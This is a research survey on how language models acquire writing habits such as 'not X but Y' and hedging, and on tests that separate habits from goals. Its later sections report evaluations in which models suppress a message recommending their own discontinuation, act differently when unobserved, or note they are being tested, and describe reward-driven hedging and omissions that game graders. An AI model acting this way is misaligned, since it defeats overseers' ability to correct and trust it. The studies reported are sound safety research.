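Editing allows a closer comparison, because a person and a model can start from the same draft. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used 86 argumentative essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021. Each student revised their draft after receiving comments from an expert. Three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, later revised the same drafts using the same comments.

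The students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31–56%. This made the prose more impersonal, with fewer uses of "I" and "we" and fewer references to the writer's own experience. The experts' comments alone can't explain the difference, since the students had the same comments.

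Claude Haiku also changed the argument of one essay while correcting its grammar. The student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps" America was not ready for them. The edited version said the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and dropped the "perhaps".

The three models' edits moved the essays' content in a similar direction. This may help explain why Modarres and colleagues found rewriting so hard to attribute. A model can score low in that test even if it changes its source heavily, because other models may make similar changes.

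In a second experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a model. Compared with people who had no access, those who relied heavily on the model were 68.9% more likely to write a neutral essay, and their essays contained about half as many pronouns. However, participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. If so, the model didn't cause all of the difference in neutrality.

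### From wording to content

Models also have defaults in what they choose to write about. In *Narrative Landscape*, six models planned a story by choosing 20 of 200 constraints on its events, style, characters and setting. Each model did this 160 times under each of three instructions, with the list shuffled each time.

The study measures repetition with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of constraints that two plans share divided by the number that appear in either. Under the basic instruction, GPT-5 averaged 0.307, or about nine shared choices out of 20, and Qwen-Max averaged 0.082, or about three. Random picks would share two. In 160 attempts, GPT-5 never chose 77 of the 200 constraints, although random picking would almost certainly have used them all.

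*Narrative Landscape* concludes that models typically differ more from one another than a single model differs between instructions. GPT-4.1 is a large exception. Asking it for creativity made its plans more alike, raising their similarity from 0.134 to 0.246, or from about five shared choices to eight. That change is bigger than the gap between GPT-5 and o4-mini under the basic instruction.

These results extend the evidence from phrasing to content, but only the content of story plans, since the study did not analyse finished stories. It also did not include human writers for comparison, and a novelist who planned 160 stories from the same list might return to favourite themes even more often than GPT-5 did.

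### Changing models and changing writers

A model's style can change between versions. Modarres and colleagues could tell Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B in 66% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The tricolon study's counts for GPT-5.1 and the other models it covered may therefore not hold for later versions.

Bakhshi and Nieth's group used only human texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so that no chatbot could have helped write them. Some of Bakhshi's human essays are therefore more than a decade older than the model essays, and part of any difference between them could reflect changes in what people write about or how they write.

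Using recent texts creates the opposite problem. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* cites an analysis in which a detector classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference as model-written, although the conference forbade model-written reviews. If models had written 21% of Bakhshi's expert essays, the measured human average would have been 4.44 tricolons instead of 3.73, and the measured gap between people and models would have been 21% smaller.

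Researchers can reduce this error by excluding texts that a detector flags, or by watching people write. Neither method would remove habits people have picked up from reading chatbot text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also cites evidence that model-like patterns have begun to appear in people's speech. If future studies find a smaller gap, the cause could be a change in either models' writing or people's.

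## Tracing tendencies to training

A developer who wants to change a model's habit, such as listing things in threes, needs to know where it comes from. It could come from the pre-training text, the example dialogues used in fine-tuning, or the preferences and rewards used after that. Outsiders can rarely inspect any of these for a commercial model, but they can study open models at successive stages of training, public preference datasets, and reward models, which developers train to score responses and then use to steer post-training.

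### How a slight preference becomes a default

Preference training starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt. A rater, who may be a person or another model, picks the better response in each pair. Developers then fit a reward model whose scores r predict these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is again the function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In the last step, an algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses with higher scores, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. In theory, the best trade-off between the two gives each response y the probability

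π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability before this step and β is the strength of the penalty. If a phrase adds a fixed amount δ to the score of any response that contains it, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^(δ/β).

In this invented example, a phrase appears in 5% of replies before training. When two replies are otherwise equally good, raters choose the one with the phrase 55% of the time, so δ is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

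| Penalty β | Odds of the phrase multiplied by | Replies with the phrase after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 74% |

Raters who only slightly prefer the phrase can therefore produce a model that uses it in three-quarters of its replies. None of them wanted it that often, but each saw only one pair of replies at a time, and the repetition becomes tiresome only over many replies.

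In practice, developers usually stop training before the theoretical optimum, and the value of a phrase depends on its context. A model can also pick up a phrase through imitation rather than rewards, when it is fine-tuned on dialogues that another model wrote.

### "Not X but Y" in human and model text

The best-studied case is the family of constructions that reject one idea and replace it with another, as in "This is not a setback but an opportunity". In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin version, *bushi X, ershi Y*. Five commercial models answered 1,061 Chinese prompts and used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 times in human answers to different prompts. The human writers used it only 38 times in total, so chance could move their rate by about a third in either direction, but every model would still be well above it.

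*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) compares 4,744 English papers on natural language processing from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026.

| Uses per 1,000 words | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "X rather than Y" | 0.134 | 0.993 |
| "X, not Y" | 0.049 | 0.201 |
| "not X but Y" | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| "not only X but Y" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "instead of" | 0.165 | 0.105 |

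The search for "not X but Y" also caught unrelated phrases, especially in the 2019 papers. Correcting for this raises the increase from 1.3-fold to about 1.9-fold, still far less than the sevenfold increase in "rather than". Many authors in 2026 probably wrote with a model's help, but nobody knows how much.

Models also wrote whole papers from real titles and abstracts. In first drafts, GPT-6-sol used "rather than" about twice per 1,000 words, and three Claude models used it 0.7 to 1.2 times. GPT-4o, from 2024, used it at most 0.3 times, so not all assistants share the habit.

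*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) compared how often Claude models and human writers used epanorthosis, or emphatic self-correction, in seven English genres. The models used it about twice as often in speeches (33.5 against 14.9 per 10,000 words) but much less often in informal answers to questions (1.3 against 8.2). Neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of genres tested, and the human speeches were at least a century old.

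### Warranted and unwarranted uses

A high frequency doesn't show that any particular use is out of place. Peng's group therefore designed a decision tree. The annotator first checks whether the use is defective, for example because it rejects something true or attributes a view to someone who doesn't hold it. Three questions follow:

1. Do X and Y form a recognisable rejection and replacement?
2. Does anything in the context give a reason to reject X?
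3. Does rejecting X settle something that was still open?

A use is substantive if it passes all three tests and optional if it fails any of them. For example, "The bottleneck is not the CPU but the disk" is substantive if the user has just said that a faster CPU didn't help. It is optional if nobody had mentioned the CPU, or if the answer had already ruled it out.

Of 307 uses by models, 45.9% were substantive, 52.8% optional and 1.3% defective. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned these labels and the researchers then audited them. In a separate check, two annotators with a background in linguistics agreed on 77 of 100 cases; they would have agreed on about half by chance.

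In human text, 63.6% of uses were substantive, but with only 33 uses, the difference from the models falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Combined with the overall rates, these shares suggest that models produce roughly 1.8 to 6.7 times as many substantive uses as people, so unwarranted corrections are only part of the excess. Either models create more occasions for a correction, or their prompts called for more corrections.

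Two researchers in Zamaraeva's group read 1,000 uses of "rather than" without knowing the source and marked those that annoyed them. One marked 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of a sample from 2026, and the other marked none from 2019 and 8.3% from 2026. Only 19 of the 138 uses that annoyed either reader annoyed both. The average 2026 paper has eight uses, so the researchers estimate that about half of these papers contain at least one that annoys a given reader. A rater who sees a single use in one response, however, would usually not be annoyed.

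### How scoring models rate edited pairs

If reward models favour the construction, they should score a text higher with it than without it. Peng and colleagues compared original answers with two edited versions, one that reversed the order ("Y, not X") and one that kept only Y. Where the construction was optional, three of five reward models scored the original above the reversed version in 68–77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth favoured the original less strongly, and the fifth favoured the reversed version. Among pairs in which another model had given both versions the same quality score, the figure for the same three models was 73–78%, though each of these sets had fewer than 70 pairs.

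Two LLM judges also compared the versions. The table shows their average preference for the original in cases where the context gave no reason to reject X. A score of 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a strong preference for the original.

| Judge | Against Y alone | Against "Y, not X" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.630 | 0.563 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.519 | 0.517 |

GPT's preference was slight. More importantly, neither judge favoured the construction more where it was substantive, with differences of at most 0.005. One sentence said that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was "not because he finally won", although nobody had said it was only about that. The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

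A version that keeps only Y is also shorter, and reward models often score longer text higher. Zamaraeva and colleagues controlled for this in 424 sentences containing "rather than". They scored each sentence as written, with the "rather than" clause deleted, and with a neutral clause of the same length in its place. Averaged over the sentences, the neutral clause recovered 54–70% of the score lost through deletion, depending on the reward model. All four models still scored the original above the neutral version in 67–71% of cases. Length therefore accounts for over half of the apparent preference for "rather than". The rest could be a preference for the contrast itself or for what the clause adds.

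### Preference data and stages of training

Both groups looked for the same preference in public datasets that pair chosen and rejected responses. In the Mandarin study, the construction appeared in 14.7% more chosen than rejected responses in the data for Tülu 3, and 26.5% more in the data for OLMo 2 (both openly documented models). These percentages come from very small counts, such as 86 chosen and 75 rejected responses among Tülu 3's 271,958 pairs. Chosen responses also tend to be longer, which leaves more room for any phrase.

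The next table gives odds ratios adjusted for length. A value above 1 means that a response with the construction was more likely to be chosen.

| Preference data | "not X but Y" | "rather than" |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, Mandarin construction | 0.95 | – |
| OLMo 2, Mandarin construction | 1.04 | – |
| Tülu 3, English, rated by GPT-4o | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
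| HelpSteer2, rated by people | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| HelpSteer3, rated by people | 1.25 | 1.24 |

Once length is taken into account, the studies find no sign of a preference for "not X but Y" in the Tülu 3 data. For Mandarin, the excess in the chosen responses disappears in both datasets, with confidence intervals of 0.67–1.33 and 0.84–1.29. Only the English study finds a preference, for "rather than" in three of its four datasets and for "not X but Y" among the human raters of HelpSteer3. The 55% in the invented illustration corresponds to odds of 1.22, and at least one dataset contains a real preference of that size.

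The evidence on training stages is less consistent. Peng's group tested 12 versions of small open models from five families. In all five families, the construction became more frequent after fine-tuning on examples. It became more frequent again after preference training in Tülu and OLMo, the only two families for which that stage was available. However, ten of the 12 versions used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, below the human rate. For OLMo, the increase after fine-tuning also becomes a decrease when cut-off answers are excluded.

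Zamaraeva's group had Tülu 3 8B write papers at three stages of post-training. The final model used "rather than" no more often than it had after fine-tuning on examples. The two results for Tülu don't contradict each other, because they concern different constructions in different languages and are based on few occurrences.

Neither group reproduced the high rates of the commercial models, so the whole route from slight preference to frequent default remains a conjecture for those models. Peng and colleagues propose testing it directly by editing the construction in the preference pairs, retraining a model from the same starting point, and repeating this with several random seeds.

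### Hedging as a way to avoid errors

Training can also reward hedging because a hedged answer gives the grader fewer statements to mark as wrong. Suppose a model describing a photograph is 60% sure that a shop is a bakery. Answering "a bakery" will be wrong 40% of the time, while "possibly a bakery or a café" is hard to contradict. If the grader only counts errors, the vague answer is safer.

A simple calculation shows how the grading rule sets the amount of hedging. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose λ points and a hedge earn 0. A model that is right with probability p gains on average from a definite answer only if

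p > λ / (1 + λ)

If errors carry no penalty, the model should always guess. If an error loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, and if an error loses 9 points, only when it is more than 90% confident. The penalty can therefore make a model too ready to guess or too cautious, even when its knowledge is the same.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write long image captions, includes two safeguards against this. A judge model compares the caption with a reference caption, checks each difference against the image and counts the errors, including hedges about things that are clearly visible. A further penalty then reduces the reward R:

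R ← R · e^(−c · max(0, n_amb − n_free))

Here n_amb is the number of ambiguous phrases, such as "might be" or "A or B", and n_free is an allowance that depends on the caption's length. The constant c sets the severity of the penalty. If c is 0.1, one ambiguous phrase over the allowance leaves 90.5% of the reward, and five leave 60.7%.

The penalty distinguishes an evasive "possibly" from a justified one only through the allowance. For each image, the training samples eight captions and rescales their rewards relative to one another. If all eight exceed the allowance by the same amount, the common factor cancels and the penalty does not discourage the excess hedging.

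A model can also avoid errors by leaving things out. When the judge gave each caption a single overall score, training reduced false claims, but the captions became much shorter and omitted more facts. Average performance on a captioning benchmark fell from 69.5 to 67.9, and to 65.8 when the judge had no reference caption. A reward based on comparing errors with those in the reference caption raised the average to 71.5. Even with that reward, penalising serious errors more heavily cut false claims from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption but raised missing facts from 0.49 to 0.92. A model that answers questions can similarly avoid errors by abstaining too often, declining even questions it could have answered.

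### Rewarding uncertainty that matches the model's own

Another approach is to reward a model for expressing as much confidence as it has. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. They estimated a model's own confidence from how consistently it answered when sampled repeatedly, as in the earlier work by Liu and Cohan on hedging words. The reward depended on how well stated confidence matched this estimate, whether the answer was correct, how well confidence matched the truth, and whether the format was right.

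The method also asks the model to predict how well its scores match. If F_gold is the share of sentences with a good match and F_pred is the model's prediction of that share, the quality of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

When a response matches better than average, the training multiplies that part of its learning signal by 1 + Z. A model that predicts 90% when the true share is 60% gets a factor of 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction.

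The researchers trained each model on 2,000 factual questions and tested it on ten datasets. The scores for matching run from 0 to 1.

| | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, matching | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B, matching | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

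GPT-5 scored 0.61 for matching and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve matching. Self-prediction was essential for Qwen but helped Llama much less. A separate Gemini model turned the numbers into words by rewriting each answer with suitable hedges, which left the matching scores almost unchanged (0.82 and 0.83). The hedges in the final text therefore reflect the tendency of the whole system, because the trained model supplies only the numbers.

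An answer can accurately reflect the model's own confidence and still be false. For Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning matched confidence to truth better, with a Brier score (a measure of error, so lower is better) of 0.20 compared with 0.26.

Improving matching can also make a model's answers less useful. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen on randomly chosen questions, its matching score reached 0.76 but its accuracy fell to 0.23, even though the reward included correctness. Accuracy held up when they instead chose the questions on which the model had rated itself best and worst. A model that declined every question and reported low confidence would be an extreme case of this problem.

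### Character training and its side effects

Developers also shape tendencies deliberately. Anthropic's character training, a form of reinforcement learning, gives Claude's responses more reward the more closely they match a written list of traits, some of which involve balance on contested political topics. As with accidental preferences, the reward makes some responses more likely than others.

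A tendency is intended if the developer chose it as a target and incidental if it is a by-product of some other target. One reply can contain both. For example, Claude might set out each side's case on rent control, which fits a published aim, and then conclude that the debate is "not a battle but a balancing act", a turn of phrase that fits no published aim.

Steering a model towards one aim can also have incidental effects on its style, as Zamaraeva and colleagues found in the UltraFeedback dataset. For each of 256,000 responses, its creators had added a randomly chosen instruction, such as to be helpful or honest, to the system prompt. Compared with the instruction to be helpful, the instruction to be honest raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% and of "rather than" by 15%, and lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. However, the models date from 2023, and prompting a model to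 be honest may not have the same effect as training it to be honest.

Newer models show a related pattern when they revise papers after a critical review. The share of "rather than" uses that avoid a stronger claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", rose from 11% to 23% for Claude models and from 6% to 26% for GPT-6-sol. The models may have qualified their claims in response to the criticism, but the study didn't test this.

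When the developer of a closed model publishes a trait it wants the model to have, this shows that the behaviour was intended, but not that training on the trait produced it. Where the company allows it, outsiders can remove the system prompt and see whether the behaviour persists. They can also test whether the behaviour stays within the scope of the stated aim. For example, a trait of balance on contested political topics would explain balanced answers about abortion, but not about which of two laptops has the longer battery life. Balance on the laptop question would suggest a side effect or another cause. A change between two versions of a model is weaker evidence, because many parts of the training usually change at once.

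The best evidence would come from training the same model with and without the trait, which only the developer can do. Experiments on open models show that such tests are informative. For example, when Phan's group trained one for political even-handedness, its answers included unrequested opposing views about as often as before.

### Reducing the overuse

Boggia tested several remedies for emphatic corrections in Italian speeches, essays and promotional texts. The remedies included small-scale training experiments and a one-line instruction to Claude models to write affirmatively.

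| Remedy | Corrections per 10,000 words before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| Preference training on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 797 plain responses | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| Choosing the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |

Preference training raised the rate even though it taught the model to rank the plain version in each training pair higher. Training a model to rank better responses higher evidently doesn't guarantee that it will write them. The sample was small, and Boggia reports no significance test for this result.

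Fine-tuning almost eliminated the construction, including uses that a good writer would keep. Boggia trained an adapter, a small set of added weights whose influence can be scaled. At 75% strength, the rate in essays was 12.3, close to the human rate of about 12, but the rate in speeches was already zero. At 25% strength, the rate in promotional texts rose from 68.5 to 96.0, so each genre would need its own setting.

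The human rate is also an uncertain target. In a check of an early version of the Italian detector, 82% of its hits in model text were correct, but only 17% of its hits in human text were. If the same error affected the baseline for essays, the true human rate would be closer to 2 than to 12.

Boggia didn't measure whether the remedies preserved the texts' meaning. Best-of-six selection also used the same detector that later measured its success, so a model could score well by switching to forms the detector misses. Something similar happened when GPT-6-sol revised the papers it had written from 2026 abstracts. "Rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94, although direct replacements within a sentence were uncommon.

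Banning the phrase would also remove the substantive uses, which made up 46% of those in the Mandarin study. Peng's group instead recommends training signals that depend on whether a correction is called for, but has not yet tested them. The idea is plausible because Claude Sonnet 5.5 made this distinction when it labelled uses with the decision tree. It did not apply the distinction when it judged which answer was better, so a reward model would probably need an explicit criterion for whether the context gives a reason to reject X.

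## Tests that separate habits from goals

How often a model hedges does not show why it hedges. Suppose two models end every answer about a medicine with the advice to check with a doctor. In one model the advice is a habit, meaning that a cue (such as the name of a drug) triggers it even when it no longer serves a purpose. In the other it serves a goal, meaning an outcome the model chooses its behaviour to achieve, such as avoiding blame if a patient comes to harm. Their answers could match word for word, and collecting more answers to the same kind of question would not show which model has the habit and which has the goal.

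The two models would behave differently if the advice could no longer prevent blame. If a hospital told both that its software deletes such advice before anyone reads it, the model with the goal should stop giving it, while the model with the habit should continue. A developer who wants to remove the behaviour needs to know which model they have, because banning the sentence would end the habit, but a model with the goal might switch to vaguer answers.

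### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists use this logic in a procedure called outcome devaluation. They train an action that earns a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the action stops. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams, in which animals learned a simple task such as pressing a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the animals developed an aversion to the reward. In the final test, the animals could perform the action again but received no reward.

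Withholding the reward keeps new learning out of the test. If the lever still delivered food, an animal might stop pressing because pressing had just led to something unpleasant. Without food, it can press less only by combining what it has already learned: that the lever produces this food and that this food makes it ill. Animals with moderate training did press less. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, summarising Adams's work and its replications, notes that animals kept pressing after much longer training.

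Long training doesn't reliably create habits. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many studies found that actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people. It also lists the ways researchers devalue outcomes for human participants. Participants may eat until they are full, see the experimenter remove the electrodes that deliver shocks, or hear that a reward has lost its value.

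A weak devaluation can make goal-directed behaviour look like a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* gives the example of smokers who kept responding to cues for tobacco after researchers had tried to satisfy their craving. The smokers knew the craving would return, so they were still collecting cigarettes for later. Ordinary mistakes can also look like habits. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, participants responded for worthless outcomes in 10.2% of trials, but they also made errors in 6.8% of trials where the outcome was still valuable. Only the difference of about three percentage points is evidence that the old response persisted.

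### A version for machines

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a machine version of the test to study compulsivity, which means repeating an action despite its unwanted consequences. The paper starts from an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Psychiatrists disagree about whether such patients have weak goal-directed control or unusually strong habits.

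In the proposed experiment, an agent earns rewards for its responses to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The researchers then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless, and test both copies without feedback. The two theories make different predictions about an agent that keeps responding.

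| | Effect of training length | Knowledge of which response earns what | After silencing the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak control by goals | Persists after brief and long training | Impaired | Still persists |
| Excess habit | Persists only after long training | Intact | Stops |

Schulz and Scheuber want the last column because they consider behaviour alone too weak a guide to the underlying mechanism. An agent can solve a simple task in many ways, so many mechanisms could produce the same responses. A language model has also been trained on descriptions of habits, and might reproduce the textbook pattern without having a habit.

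A published study illustrates the second problem. GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read stories of trauma and fell after it read relaxation texts. When three models from other developers were asked how a human reader's score would change, they predicted the direction and size of both changes, although none of the three recognised the study when asked. The published result could therefore reflect either an anxious state or a plausible continuation of the text. Silencing an internal pathway avoids this problem because the input stays the same, so any change in the response must come from the change inside the model.

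The proposal depends on finding separate components for habits and goals inside the agent, which Schulz and Scheuber accept may not be possible. They have not run the experiment. They audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and found that no study of a model trained on text had ruled out training text as the explanation.

### What each explanation of hedging predicts

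The same logic would apply to a hypothetical model that fills its answers about medicines with hedges such as "may" and "in some cases". Researchers could remove the uncertainty by supplying a document that settles the question. A user could say that every caveat will lower the answer's rating. Or the interface could offer another way to signal doubt, such as a confidence score beside each answer.

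| Source of the hedging | Uncertainty removed | User penalises caveats | Confidence score offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-driven habit | Continues while the cue is present | Continues, including needless caveats | Continues alongside the score |
| Goal of informing the user | Stops | Continues where the doubt matters | Mostly gives way to the score |
| Goal of winning approval | Continues if the user seems to like caution | Stops, even where there is doubt | Takes whichever form the user seems to like |

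No single column is enough to separate the habit from both goals. If the user likes caution, the habit and the goal of approval predict the same behaviour in the first column. Penalising caveats would separate those two, but some caveats would remain under either a habit or a goal of informing. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check whether the remaining caveats were needed.

The data for the first column are indirect. Sadi and colleagues found more hedges in wrong answers than in right ones, so hedging is somewhat related to uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined abstention, where a model declines to answer. In all four models tested, a model's stated confidence and a separate, calibrated measure of its confidence each helped predict when it would abstain. This is hard to explain if abstention is pure reflex. However,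 abstaining is different from hedging, and these particular results are correlations. A difficult topic could produce them by both lowering confidence and triggering caution. A direct test would remove the model's uncertainty without changing the topic.

The closest evidence for the second column is that urgent wording with a ban on qualifiers sharply reduced hedging. This rules out a habit that no prompt can override, but it is consistent with both seeking approval and simply following instructions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changed the value of an outcome more directly by varying the penalty for a wrong answer. A heavier penalty should make a model less willing to answer, but the models hardly adjusted their stated confidence and almost never abstained, even when extreme penalties made frequent abstention the best policy.

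That experiment penalised errors, whereas the table concerns a penalty for caveats. The result is still evidence against a goal of maximising the stated score. It doesn't establish a habit, because a model could have such a goal and fail to work out when abstaining would raise its score. The third column appears to have no data. Researchers could easily fill it by putting the same questions to a model with and without a confidence score and counting the hedges in the text.

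When a rat's food is made repellent, the lever looks the same as before, so the cue stays constant while the outcome loses its value. With a language model, the sentence that sets a penalty for caveats is part of the same text as the question, and may itself act as a cue for plain answers. Researchers could compare it with a control sentence of the same length that penalises caveats in a different task. If both sentences reduced hedging equally, the model would be reacting to the mention of a penalty rather than to the task it applies to.

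### When the outcome is already guaranteed

Another test leaves the value of the outcome alone and makes the action unnecessary. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, use it to define intention. Suppose a model gives response r in context c, and o is an outcome of that response. The researchers change the context to c_o, in which o will happen anyway, and sample a new response r′. The model intended o if

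r ≢ r′

where ≢ means that the two responses differ in meaning. In their example, a user reports a heart attack and the model says to call an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is on its way and the model now recommends aspirin, it intended the user to call one.

A useful test of hedging would be to have the user acknowledge the uncertainty first, as in "I know the evidence on this drug is thin, but what does it suggest?" The evidence is still uncertain and the user has not objected to caveats, but repeating the warning would add nothing. A model that hedges to inform could leave it out, while one that hedges out of habit would repeat it.

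A single changed response could be due to chance, so Ward and colleagues look for consistent adaptation over many examples. They define a character trait as the score that some measure assigns to a set of contexts and responses. A model shows the trait consistently if its repeated scores have a low mean squared deviation from that value. If three samples have hedging rates of 50%, 60% and 70%, the mean squared deviation from a trait of 60% is about 67 squared percentage points. It would be zero if all three rates were 60%.

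In the multiple-choice test of helpful intentions, a model had to pick a helpful action, then switch to another helpful one once the first outcome was guaranteed. The largest models, including GPT-4, scored almost perfectly. No model consistently chose an unethical action when its goal required one and a neutral action when it did not. Two Llama chat models usually chose the unethical action in both cases. By the test's definition, they did not intend the unethical outcome, because their choice did not change with the goal.

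GPT-4 wrote the scenarios and was also one of the models tested, which Ward and colleagues acknowledge as a source of circularity. The changed contexts may also hint at the answer. A model told that a user has already taken a painkiller could avoid the painkiller option because people seldom recommend what someone has just done. This would still count as intention under the definition, which refers only to behaviour.

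Ward's group also distinguishes stationary traits, which don't depend on the earlier conversation, from reflective traits, which mirror it. GPT-4's truthfulness was reflective when the context contained many untruthful answers. If hedging is reflective too, a model's earlier caveats could prompt it to add more, and a test in a fresh conversation would miss this.

### Changing what an action would achieve

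The largest attempt to test for goals through behaviour comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated environments and collected 628,653 samples. Each environment gave the model a chance to act in an unsanctioned way, meaning one that people would disapprove of. In one environment, an assistant selects important workplace messages for a chief executive, and the unsanctioned action is to suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

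Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of the environments independently. They called six of them strategic:

- whether the system prompt gives the model a goal
- whether that model's values conflict with those of the humans
- whether the model faces replacement or restriction
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether its written reasoning is private

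The six non-strategic features were instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag in which the model writes its reasoning.

Sensitivity to the strategic features is evidence of goals because these features change what an action would gain or risk. An assistant that suppresses the message more often when the message threatens it, when nobody will check and when suppression would succeed is behaving as if suppression were a means to an end. A habit would not be expected to follow that pattern unless the changes happened to add or remove its cue. The researchers studied changes instead of overall rates for the same reason. A model that interferes with its own shutdown in one contrived scenario might tend to preserve itself, or it might do almost anything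 in a scenario built to provoke it, and varying the threat helps to separate these explanations.

To compare the two groups of features, the researchers fitted statistical models with the strategic features only, the non-strategic features only, both or neither. Let A, B and C be the improvements in fit over the last of these from the strategic features, the non-strategic features and both together. The strategic share is

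(A + (C − B)) / 2C

This averages what the strategic features explain on their own and what they add once the others are in the model. If A is 60, B is 50 and C is 100, the share is (60 + 50)/200, or 55%.

The strategic share averaged slightly over half and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with conclusive data. It showed no clear trend with capability, though more capable models tended to be more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's. In 92% of the cases where a stated goal or a conflict had a significant effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour.

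The share covers only the variation that the 12 features explain, so it doesn't mean that the behaviour is half goals and half habits. The categories also don't match the distinction between habits and goals. The instruction to avoid misaligned behaviour is classed as "non-strategic", but a model with the goal of serving its operator would follow it. A strategic feature can also have an innocent effect. In an environment where the user asks the assistant to draft emails, recent Claude models almost never withheld a requested email unless there was a goal conflict. In the transcripts, they often asked the user for clarification first, as a careful employee might.

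The feature closest to outcome devaluation is whether the unsanctioned action would work, and its effect was small. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models responded less to consequences than to whatever stood out in the story. They add that this feature was often harder to notice than a threat or a conflict, which could take up several paragraphs. They also don't know whether the models understood it as intended. The test would be stronger if researchers first asked the model whether the action would succeed, then analysed only the cases in which it had understood.

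The results may not transfer to ordinary use. The researchers saw hardly any unsanctioned behaviour at first and had to adjust the environments until it appeared. If they had made these adjustments with a threat always present, removing the threat afterwards would probably have reduced the behaviour through regression to the mean, even if the threat itself had no effect. They therefore tried each adjustment on random combinations of features and random models. This protects the comparison between features from that bias, but the environments remain artificial, and some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested.

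### Pursuing a goal and choosing one

A model can also have a goal and pursue it half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its capabilities for a goal stated in the prompt:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ the result of acting at random, and R* the result it would get by using its capabilities fully. For example, a model might have to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices average 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

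The researchers estimated R* by testing the parts of a task separately. In the tower task, a model could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained an error. All eight models took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers.

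The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks: gathering information, thinking through arrangements, carrying out a plan, and doing all three together. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when the researchers measured how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This supports goal-directedness as a disposition, at least among these models from 2025 or earlier and in a blocks environment.

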